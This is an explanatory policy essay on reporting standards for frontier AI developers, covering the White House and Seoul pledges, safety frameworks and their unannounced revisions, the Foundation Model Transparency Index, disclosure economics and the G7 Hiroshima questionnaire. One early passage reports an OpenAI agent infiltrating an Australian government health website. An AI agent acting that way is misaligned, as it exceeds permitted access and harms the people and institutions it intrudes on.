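# Reporting Standards for Frontier AI Developers and Their Value to Government Oversight

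## What developers can report and why governments might want a common standard

Reporting standards for frontier AI developers are shared questions, definitions and formats for the information that companies building the most capable AI models give to officials, auditors or the general public. Interest in these standards comes from the fact that a handful of companies know what their models can do, how well they guard them and what has gone wrong with them, while the officials responsible for public safety know mainly what the companies choose to tell them.

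From outside, a government cannot see the results of a company's dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It also cannot see how well the company protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy and run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists insider-threat detection and access controls among these protections, but outsiders cannot tell whether leading developers have them in place. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, is just as hard to observe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI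 research, with little outside oversight. In the extreme case, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, a company might train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

Incidents can also stay out of view, even when the victim is a government. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, infiltrated an Australian government health website. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman, Australia's government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate, and in November 2026 it accepted 18 recommendations from a review. One was to consider mandatory incident reporting with fixed deadlines.

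*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish, and they averaged 40.69 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, so a company can publish most of what the index measures. The index covers only public disclosure, and a company with a low score may still tell a government agency a good deal in private.

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and US state laws use a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the frontier by performance, including any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. Performance is more closely related to risk than computing power is. But a developer can estimate its computing needs before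 training starts and can't test a model until it exists, so a computing threshold can trigger duties earlier.

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks the company tests for, what results would trigger action, and what that action would be. With each new model they usually publish a system card (also called a model card or model report), which describes the model's abilities, limits, test results and safeguards. An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model has caused harm or behaved dangerously. Some reporting schemes also cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

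In an independent audit, a body that the developer does not control checks the developer's statements or practices. Brundage and colleagues divide the auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for training compute, so an auditor can verify very little in a vague report. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or of the company that developed it.

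### Three questions that sort any arrangement

Reporting arrangements vary widely, but they can be sorted by who receives the information, who defines its content, and what compels the company to provide it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written by ten researchers including Google DeepMind staff, proposes in detail who should receive which information. Developers would send details of training runs, such as a model's architecture and data, only to government, since competitors could exploit them. They would share safety test results, incidents, near misses and descriptions of safeguards with government, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap, since a technique for making a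 model behave as intended is a safeguard but also part of what makes the model capable. Bommasani and colleagues lean further towards publication, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice a technology's harms and governments have limited resources to look for them.

Official documents often don't specify what developers' reports should contain, which leaves the decision to the companies. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight policy frameworks and found that they commonly call for technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets and incident reports. Most gave little detail on what any of these should contain or what form they should take.

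Reporting arrangements fall into three main types, depending on whether the law requires a report and who decides its contents. Under voluntary disclosure, the company decides whether to report and what to include. A current example is the accord between the White House and six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Under the second type, the law requires a document but lets the company choose the risks, tests and thresholds. California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it in New York and Illinois largely work this way for safety frameworks, but they also set deadlines for incident notices. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives these as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Under the third type, the law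 requires a report and a regulator or an official code lists what it must cover. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to this.

Developers can report the same content without a law requiring it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers can choose whether to use it. A government that wants comparable reports therefore has to decide which questions the reports should answer and whether to require developers to answer them, and the arguments for each decision are different.

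### The argument in five steps

Kolt and colleagues want reporting to do three things: make people aware of risks, push developers towards better safety practices, and give policymakers enough visibility to respond. Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar position under the motto "trust but verify". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had requested their work in September 2024, the month in which he vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047, and they published it in June 2025 without endorsing any particular legislation. Neither group numbers its reasoning, but the case that emerges from the two works runs as follows:

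1. The developer holds safety information that the government lacks.
2. Reporting transfers that information to the government.
3. Shared definitions make different developers' reports comparable.
4. The government can check the reports and use them.
5. That use changes what developers do, or what policy requires of them.

Each step depends on the ones before it. Even perfectly comparable reports are useless to an agency that has no one to read them. Only the claim about shared definitions specifically supports a common standard, since the other claims would support any kind of reporting.

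Developers generally hold information about their models that governments lack. Regulators have often been caught off guard, and Kolt and colleagues point to early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products). But developers can disclose only what they have found out, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology this new. Reporting duties might even leave developers knowing less, because a company that must disclose the results of rigorous safety tests has a reason to run fewer of them, a danger that Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as reporting, but a reporting standard does not create that duty by itself.

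Companies may withhold information because they fear that competitors will learn their secrets, that admitting a failure will damage their reputation, that a report will be used as evidence in a lawsuit, or that rivals will not report. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing company names from reports that go to other developers, giving legal safe harbours to those who report, and taking an upfront deposit that a company gets back gradually as it takes part in good faith. Under a regulatory scheme, they would add penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Making reporting mandatory does not guarantee compliance, however. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They also recommend starting with a short list of reportable harms, since past schemes with very broad criteria risked burying important reports among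 trivial ones.

Some information is dangerous to publish. For example, a description of what a model knows about pathogens could help someone who intends harm. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer leave such details out of its public report, show them to an independent third party, and include that party's statement in the report.

#### What comparability requires

Two reports are comparable if a reader can draw conclusions from the differences between them. Reports can easily fail to meet this condition. Suppose two developers each report that a new model "passed" a biology test, meaning that it scored below the mark at which the company would add safeguards. Developer A set the mark at 60 per cent, gave its model no tools and allowed one attempt at each question. Its model scored 55 per cent. Developer B set the mark at 40 per cent, let its model search the web and run biology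 software, and counted a question as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Its model scored 35 per cent.

A's model got more answers right with much less help, and it would have failed under B's conditions, but a reader who sees only that both models passed will think they are equally safe. A common standard could prevent this by setting the same pass mark, tools and number of attempts for every developer. A more modest standard would let developers choose these themselves but require them to report their choices, so that readers could at least see that the two results are not comparable.

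*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how three companies had reported on a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its model o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. The easier format had probably hidden a gain in capability. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so the problem was a lack of shared practice more than a lapse by OpenAI.

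The same comparison found that Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology result but no score for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human score without the intervals. The models compared date from spring 2025, but the problem has continued. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers 101,843 test results for 5,816 models, describes systematic gaps in reporting and concludes that readers cannot reliably compare results across sources.

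The STREAM checklist, by McCaslin and colleagues, takes the modest approach of setting standards for how tests are reported, not for the tests themselves. Its 28 criteria include reporting what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which safeguards were active during the test, how testers drew out the model's best performance, how many times they ran the test, and how human experts performed. Reed and colleagues applied the checklist and found seven criteria that none of the three companies' reports met, including full details of how testers had drawn out performance. But better reporting doesn't fix a flawed test, and *The Closing Window* warns that existing tests often miss important capabilities and that it is hard to translate a score into a level of risk. If a government writes the wrong test into a rule, companies will have an incentive to train for it, and their results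 will be comparable but of little use.

#### Checking the reports and acting on them

Kolt and colleagues write that to make use of reports, a government needs secure handling of sensitive information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Few agencies have all of these, and building them costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to exceed the cost. Cyber incident reporting covers a much wider field than frontier AI.

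It is also difficult to check whether reports are true. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen as a warning. The company manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, so regulators received false figures even though they had a standard test and could compare the results. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that disclosure needs auditors with deep access to confidential material. Of the four levels of assurance they describe, only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even an audited report still rests partly on trust in the developer.

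Bommasani and colleagues say governments could use the information to judge AI products before buying them, work out whether existing safety practices make further rules necessary, and direct limited enforcement staff to the right cases. They also hope for a "race to the top", in which companies improve their practices because outsiders can compare them. These benefits depend on people acting on the information. Critics warn of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose information without making substantive changes, and the California report's answer is a concrete plan for how officials will analyse developers' reports and base decisions on them. Such a plan is most useful if it exists before the reports arrive, because an agency that has already decided how it would respond to a worrying biology result can tell developers which details it needs.

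Reporting also takes staff time, can expose trade secrets and, in the United States, may conflict with the constitutional protection against compelled speech. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies already have much of the information, and that norms in this young industry are so undeveloped that transparency can improve with little or no sacrifice of other values. That is plausible for facts such as the number of test runs, but less so for forecasts and judgements of risk, which take more work to produce. American courts are also more likely to uphold mandates for "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures than for highly subjective ones. Both considerations favour a standard that begins with plain facts about tests and incidents.

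### The historical comparisons

Bommasani and colleagues cite the tobacco and energy industries as evidence that the public can be harmed when companies keep what they know private. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous", and weaker federal regulation overrode stronger state efforts. Energy companies had sound projections of global warming decades ago. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise by 25 per cent by 2000, yet a 1980 booklet from the institute played down the risk.

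These cases support the claim that companies can know more than they say, but they are weaker evidence that reporting would have changed the outcome. The US Surgeon General had publicly linked smoking to lung cancer by 1964, two years before that mild warning appeared, so a shortage of published evidence was not the only obstacle. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency necessary but insufficient, and they say they do not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers.

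In the report's account, the early internet was a case of known risks and slow action. Researchers were writing openly about poor computer security in the 1970s, and in 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. The student was convicted, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the network became commercial. The report's success stories are pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, and in each the government went beyond collecting information and set rules for the product itself.

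## Safety documents that companies publish by choice

Promises that frontier developers made to the White House in 2023 and to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 shaped the safety documents they publish voluntarily. Breaking these promises carried no penalty, so the companies' record since then shows how much a government can learn without imposing a legal duty.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

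On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. The text, held in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes a promise to report publicly on each system's capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use. The companies also promised to share information with governments and each other about managing risks, to test systems before release and to protect model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple signed in July 2024.

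The promises were narrower than they sounded. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted on the day of the July announcement that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

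The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. The UK and South Korean governments announced them jointly, with 16 signatories, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had added more names by February 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies would publicly explain any changes to their approach and the reasons for them.

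The Seoul text also let companies withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justified. They would still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Each company decides when these exceptions apply.

There was already some reason to doubt promises of this kind. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided access.

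### What the main developers publish in 2026

Safety frameworks are the most direct product of the Seoul pledge. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve from the twelve developers that have published a framework. Anthropic had issued nine versions, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver two each. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI all revised theirs in 2026. The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because California and the European Union now attach duties to them. Anthropic also maintains a separate compliance framework whose wording closely follows the California law.

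Besides system cards, some developers publish reports on how criminals and governments have misused their products. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists eight such reports from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025 and two from Anthropic in 2025. It found none from Meta about the company's frontier models. Some developers also answer the G7's voluntary common questionnaire. Six technology companies signed the White House accord of 2026.

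### Why silence might force companies to disclose

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published arguments implying that voluntary disclosure should be enough. In Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a seller knows how good its product is and buyers do not. The seller can withhold information but cannot lie. Under these conditions, buyers end up learning the quality of every product.

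Suppose that five developers have safety quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that customers reward each one according to the quality they expect. If all five stay silent, customers expect the average, which is 3, so Developer 5 gains by proving its quality. Customers then expect the four silent developers to average 2.5, and Developer 4 now loses by staying silent. The same reasoning then applies to Developer 3 and Developer 2, in a process that economists call unravelling.

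| Developers still silent | Quality customers expect from a silent developer | Next to disclose | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Developer 5 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Developer 4 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Developer 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Developer 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | None | 0 |

Developer 1 can stay silent, but everyone knows why. If a government could rely on this process, it would not need a reporting law, because competition would lead developers to disclose the information.

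The argument works only if the audience can check developers' claims. If Developer 1 could announce a quality of 5 whether or not it was true, the audience would learn nothing from announcements and the process would never start.

The cost of disclosure must also be low, because the gain from disclosing shrinks with each step and even a moderate cost stops the process partway. If disclosing costs the equivalent of 1.2 points of quality, Developers 5 and 4 still disclose, but Developer 3 stays silent because it would gain only 1 point. Customers then expect a quality of 2 from every silent developer, which overrates Developer 1. A safety regulator would most want to know about the developers that stay silent.

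Finally, the audience has to treat silence as bad news. If customers assume that a silent developer is about average, at 3, then Developers 1 and 2 are better off saying nothing and Developer 3 has no reason to speak. This assumption may be reasonable, because a developer that never ran a biology test has no result to disclose, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad result or has none.

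Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested how audiences respond to voluntary disclosure in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, receivers should treat silence as a 1, and senders should reveal any higher number.

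In practice, senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent, so senders with low numbers had good reason to withhold them. On average, senders predicted these guesses accurately. Receivers became more sceptical when the experimenters told them the true number after each round.

Customers of AI companies rarely get that kind of feedback about severe risks. Someone who uses a model to write software will not learn from using it whether it could help someone make a pathogen, or how well the developer protects the weights. The players in the experiment also knew the rules and that the sender held a number, so they had an easier task than most people who read system cards. A government agency with specialist staff might be more sceptical, but it would need a way to penalise the developer, such as refusing to buy the model.

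### What the transparency index has measured

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of what developers disclose to the public. Its researchers define 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds a model, the model itself and how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy, and it can contest its score before publication. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), relied on information that was already public. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports. For the 2025 edition they used company reports when available and otherwise searched for the information themselves.

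| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Company reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 company reports, 6 by researchers | 40.69 | 95 |

In October 2026, *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about the first stage of training, took its 24 indicators from the 2025 edition, which was still current.

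*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the fall in the average score from 58 to about 41 as a deterioration, but the two averages are not directly comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers made others stricter, added 55 new ones and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Better evidence of decline comes from individual companies that stopped publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024, but only seven of the 23 the researchers contacted did so in 2025.

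In the 2025 edition, companies disclosed more about their models' capabilities than about their risks, a difference that doesn't depend on comparisons across years. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. The index's researchers suggest that this is because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results may increase the developer's legal liability. In the terms of the five-developer example, disclosing risks is costly and the audience can check very little of what it reads.

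The scores also don't look like what unravelling predicts. IBM scored 95, but xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The researchers infer that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but see little reward for a high one. This evidence is limited because the index measures openness, not safety, and a safe company that publishes little could score low. It does show that one company's openness doesn't necessarily force its rivals to follow.

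### How far companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 per cent and Apple lowest at 13.3 per cent. Every company had reported its models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, and its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

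The overall average could be too low or too high. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company may have kept the others without leaving any public evidence. But many companies scored full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they do not make models that produce either. The study also could not separate what companies did because of the pledge from what they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, which were vague and did not require companies to show how they had met them. The two researchers who first scored each item agreed only 75.6 per cent of the time, partly because the wording was ambiguous.

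The Seoul pledge had a more definite test, since each signatory had to publish a framework. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten come from the 16 original signatories, and the other two are from Magic and Nvidia. The six original signatories not on the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM is missing despite its record score on the transparency index, which shows that general openness about a model does not guarantee a plan for severe risks.

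*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies' commitments in the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and a low score does not by itself mean that a company broke the Seoul pledge. But a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall reflects choices on which at least one competitor has already done better.

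Some of the criteria correspond closely to the Seoul text, in which the signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that the frameworks did not define in measurable terms. The signatories had also promised to halt in extreme cases, but most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A government cannot predict from such a document what the company will do, and it will struggle to show afterwards that the company departed from it.

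#### Changes that companies did not announce

Companies have also often failed to keep their promise to explain changes in public. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked each important change against the company's account of the revision. He traced eight revisions that came with an account and found 392 important changes in them. For 64 per cent of these changes, a reader could not learn from the account which commitment had changed and in what direction. Under a more lenient standard, which gives credit for mentioning the general type of commitment, the figure was 30 per cent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

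Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the strict standard, companies did not announce 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had referred to a substantial acceleration in AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The revised version dropped the number and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI's earlier framework had promised to continue enabling external research and government access. The second version kept only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve items in its list of changes.

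Zhu's exact percentages deserve some caution because he designed the coding scheme and made the final decisions, and the coders who checked his work were all AI models. They often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. However, when two other models coded a sample of 50 items, the share of unannounced changes moved by only a few percentage points. Zhu does not claim that companies hid the changes deliberately. A weaker commitment can be a sensible correction, but a government cannot judge whether it is without knowing about the change.

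#### Incidents and notice to governments

The Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents and for commitments to notify a government when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, both of which matter more to a government than to a customer. It found no incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to tell a US government body if a model needed protections above the second level of its safety scale. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with authorities if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not mitigated. The institute found no commitment to notify a government from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

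OpenAI told the institute that it had formal plans for responding to incidents and could quickly withdraw a model worldwide. Such plans can limit harm, but they do not oblige the company to tell anyone about an incident. Several of the companies also share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, under an agreement between the companies. These findings cover documents up to about October 2025 and depend on what the institute could find in public, so they do not rule out private arrangements with governments. Other governments and the public could not rely on any such arrangements.

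### Two late system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a system card. TechCrunch reported the omission in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. The card appeared on 16 April, and outside experts told TechCrunch that it contained too little detail to judge the model's risks.

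In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google told *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and others had tested its models. The dispute is hard to settle because the signatories promised to report publicly on capabilities and limitations but set no deadline and did not say whether an experimental release counts. A rule that defined "release" and set a deadline would have made the answer clear.

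xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results. xAI's card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

In both cases the company published a card after outsiders complained, so criticism may have had some effect. But the public had already been using the models for weeks, and during that time outsiders could not tell whether the company had bad results or was just slow to write up good ones. The timing is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which concluded that competitive pressure was far outpacing safety norms in the industry.

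### Does voluntary disclosure bring speed and candour?

Supporters of voluntary measures argue that a legal duty would lock in reporting practices too early and encourage defensive, lawyerly answers. As Wang and colleagues summarise the case, companies without legal requirements can try different approaches, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and use the same approach in several countries. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* used similar reasoning in 2023 when it asked developers to publish their safety policies while practice was still evolving. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* says that standards should start as "flexible, lightweight requirements" and adapt as consensus develops. That argument supports flexible rules, though, which a legislature could write into law.

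The record partly supports the claim about speed. Developers invented safety frameworks and published them before California or the European Union required any, giving lawmakers working examples to build on. Companies have also revised their frameworks often, but Zhu's results suggest that most revisions to existing commitments weakened them. Fast adaptation also helps a government only if officials can follow the changes. Anthropic has shown that this is feasible by publishing marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, showing every edit. It did not publish one for its largest revision, version 3.0. Zhu found 86 important changes in that version and judged that, under the strict standard, the company's account failed to identify 58 of them.

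There is also some evidence of candour. Companies seem to disclose more when outsiders keep asking specific questions than when they have only made general promises. When the transparency index's researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, though no law required it. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies had described how they protect model weights, partly in response to the index. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had found such information from only five of the 16 companies they scored, a partly different group.

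Companies have been least candid where the information could hurt them. Developers disclose very little about their training data while copyright holders are suing several of them, and they publish less about risks than about capabilities. No reporting duty caused this reticence. Companies fear lawsuits and competitors even when disclosure is voluntary, so keeping it voluntary does not remove the incentive to write defensively. The legal safe harbours that Kolt and colleagues proposed might encourage more candour than leaving reports optional.

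This evidence does not prove that legal duties work better. Zhu found that companies left 60 per cent of important changes unannounced in three revisions made before California's law took effect in January 2026, and 67 per cent in five made afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made any difference. The results still fit his explanation that companies can meet a duty to justify a revision with a general statement. He proposes requiring them to list each change and its direction.

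Deadlines also have a drawback. The essay *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* predicts that companies will press their safety staff to rush any requirement tied to a release, and that the work will be worse as a result. Regulators could reduce that pressure by setting a reporting date that does not depend on the release, but companies would then release some models before publishing their test results, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 under the voluntary system.

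## The G7's voluntary common questionnaire

When companies decide for themselves what to publish, readers struggle to compare the results. The voluntary Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is meant to solve this by having all participants answer the same questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, runs the framework for the G7 group of large advanced economies.

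G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, their ministers adopted a policy framework that includes a code of conduct with 11 voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI, such as reducing risks and reporting publicly. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the G7 committed in March 2024 to monitoring how companies applied the code. The monitoring relies on companies reporting on themselves through a questionnaire that the OECD designed, tested that summer and launched in February 2025.

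### What the form asks and what the OECD checks

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The sections cover risk identification, risk management and security, published documentation, internal governance (including incident handling), labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. One question has a yes-or-no field, and the rest take free-text answers of any length. A few ask for specifics, such as how often the company reviews its security, but none asks for a test score or the name of a model.

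A company submits its answers online, attests that they are accurate, and is supposed to report again at least every 12 months. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* keeps the first cycle's rules for checking submissions. OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, so a reply that merely directs the reader to the company's website can pass.

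The OECD may ask for supporting information in private. It can also remove a company from its list of participants if the company's answers prove inaccurate or its conduct does not match them. But OECD staff do not verify the answers, so someone else would usually have to discover the problem. The terms now posted with the OECD's list of reports also forbid companies from including confidential information, so the reports cannot contain the technical details that Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to share only with governments.

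### The first cycle

At the launch, 13 companies promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All 13, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reported during 2025, although Amazon's report appeared in October, six months after the first deadline. The OECD published 19 reports in the first batch and had published 25 by the end of the year. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI did not submit reports, and no Chinese developer appears on the list. Nine of the 25 reports came from Japan, and one from a preparatory school in South Korea.

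According to Bogen and colleagues, the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025 ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and half had 17 or fewer. Microsoft's was the longest at 60 pages, while OpenAI's had 30, Google's 28, Amazon's 23 and Anthropic's 10. Length is a poor guide to content, however. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, submitted 43 pages but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

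#### Two answers about security

One question covers how a company protects its systems, including how it limits access to unreleased model weights and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. According to Bommasani and colleagues, outsiders cannot confirm that leading developers have these protections in place. OpenAI answered at length in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), but a regulator would still need to ask about each part of the answer.

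| Subject | What OpenAI reported | What a regulator would still need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Only people whose roles require it have access | How many people have access, and who approves it? |
| Insider threats | A dedicated team monitors for unusual behaviour and investigates it | Has anyone tested whether the team would catch a thief? |
| Outside checks | An independent auditor reviews security at least once a year | Who was the auditor, and what did it find? |
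| Frequency of reviews | The company reviews its controls continuously | When did it last change a control as a result? |

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence referring readers to two sections of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its practices. Those sections might be as detailed as OpenAI's answer, but Anthropic can change them after submitting its report. By July 2026, the hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page described how the company complies with California's SB 53, which became law after Anthropic answered the questionnaire. A regulator who followed the reference then could not have been sure of reading the same text that was there in April 2025.

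A regulator could learn from OpenAI's answer that the company claims to have an insider threat team and annual audits, and could ask it for proof. Comparing the two companies' answers would not show that OpenAI protects its weights better than Anthropic does, because the answers differ mostly because the companies prefer to publish in different places.

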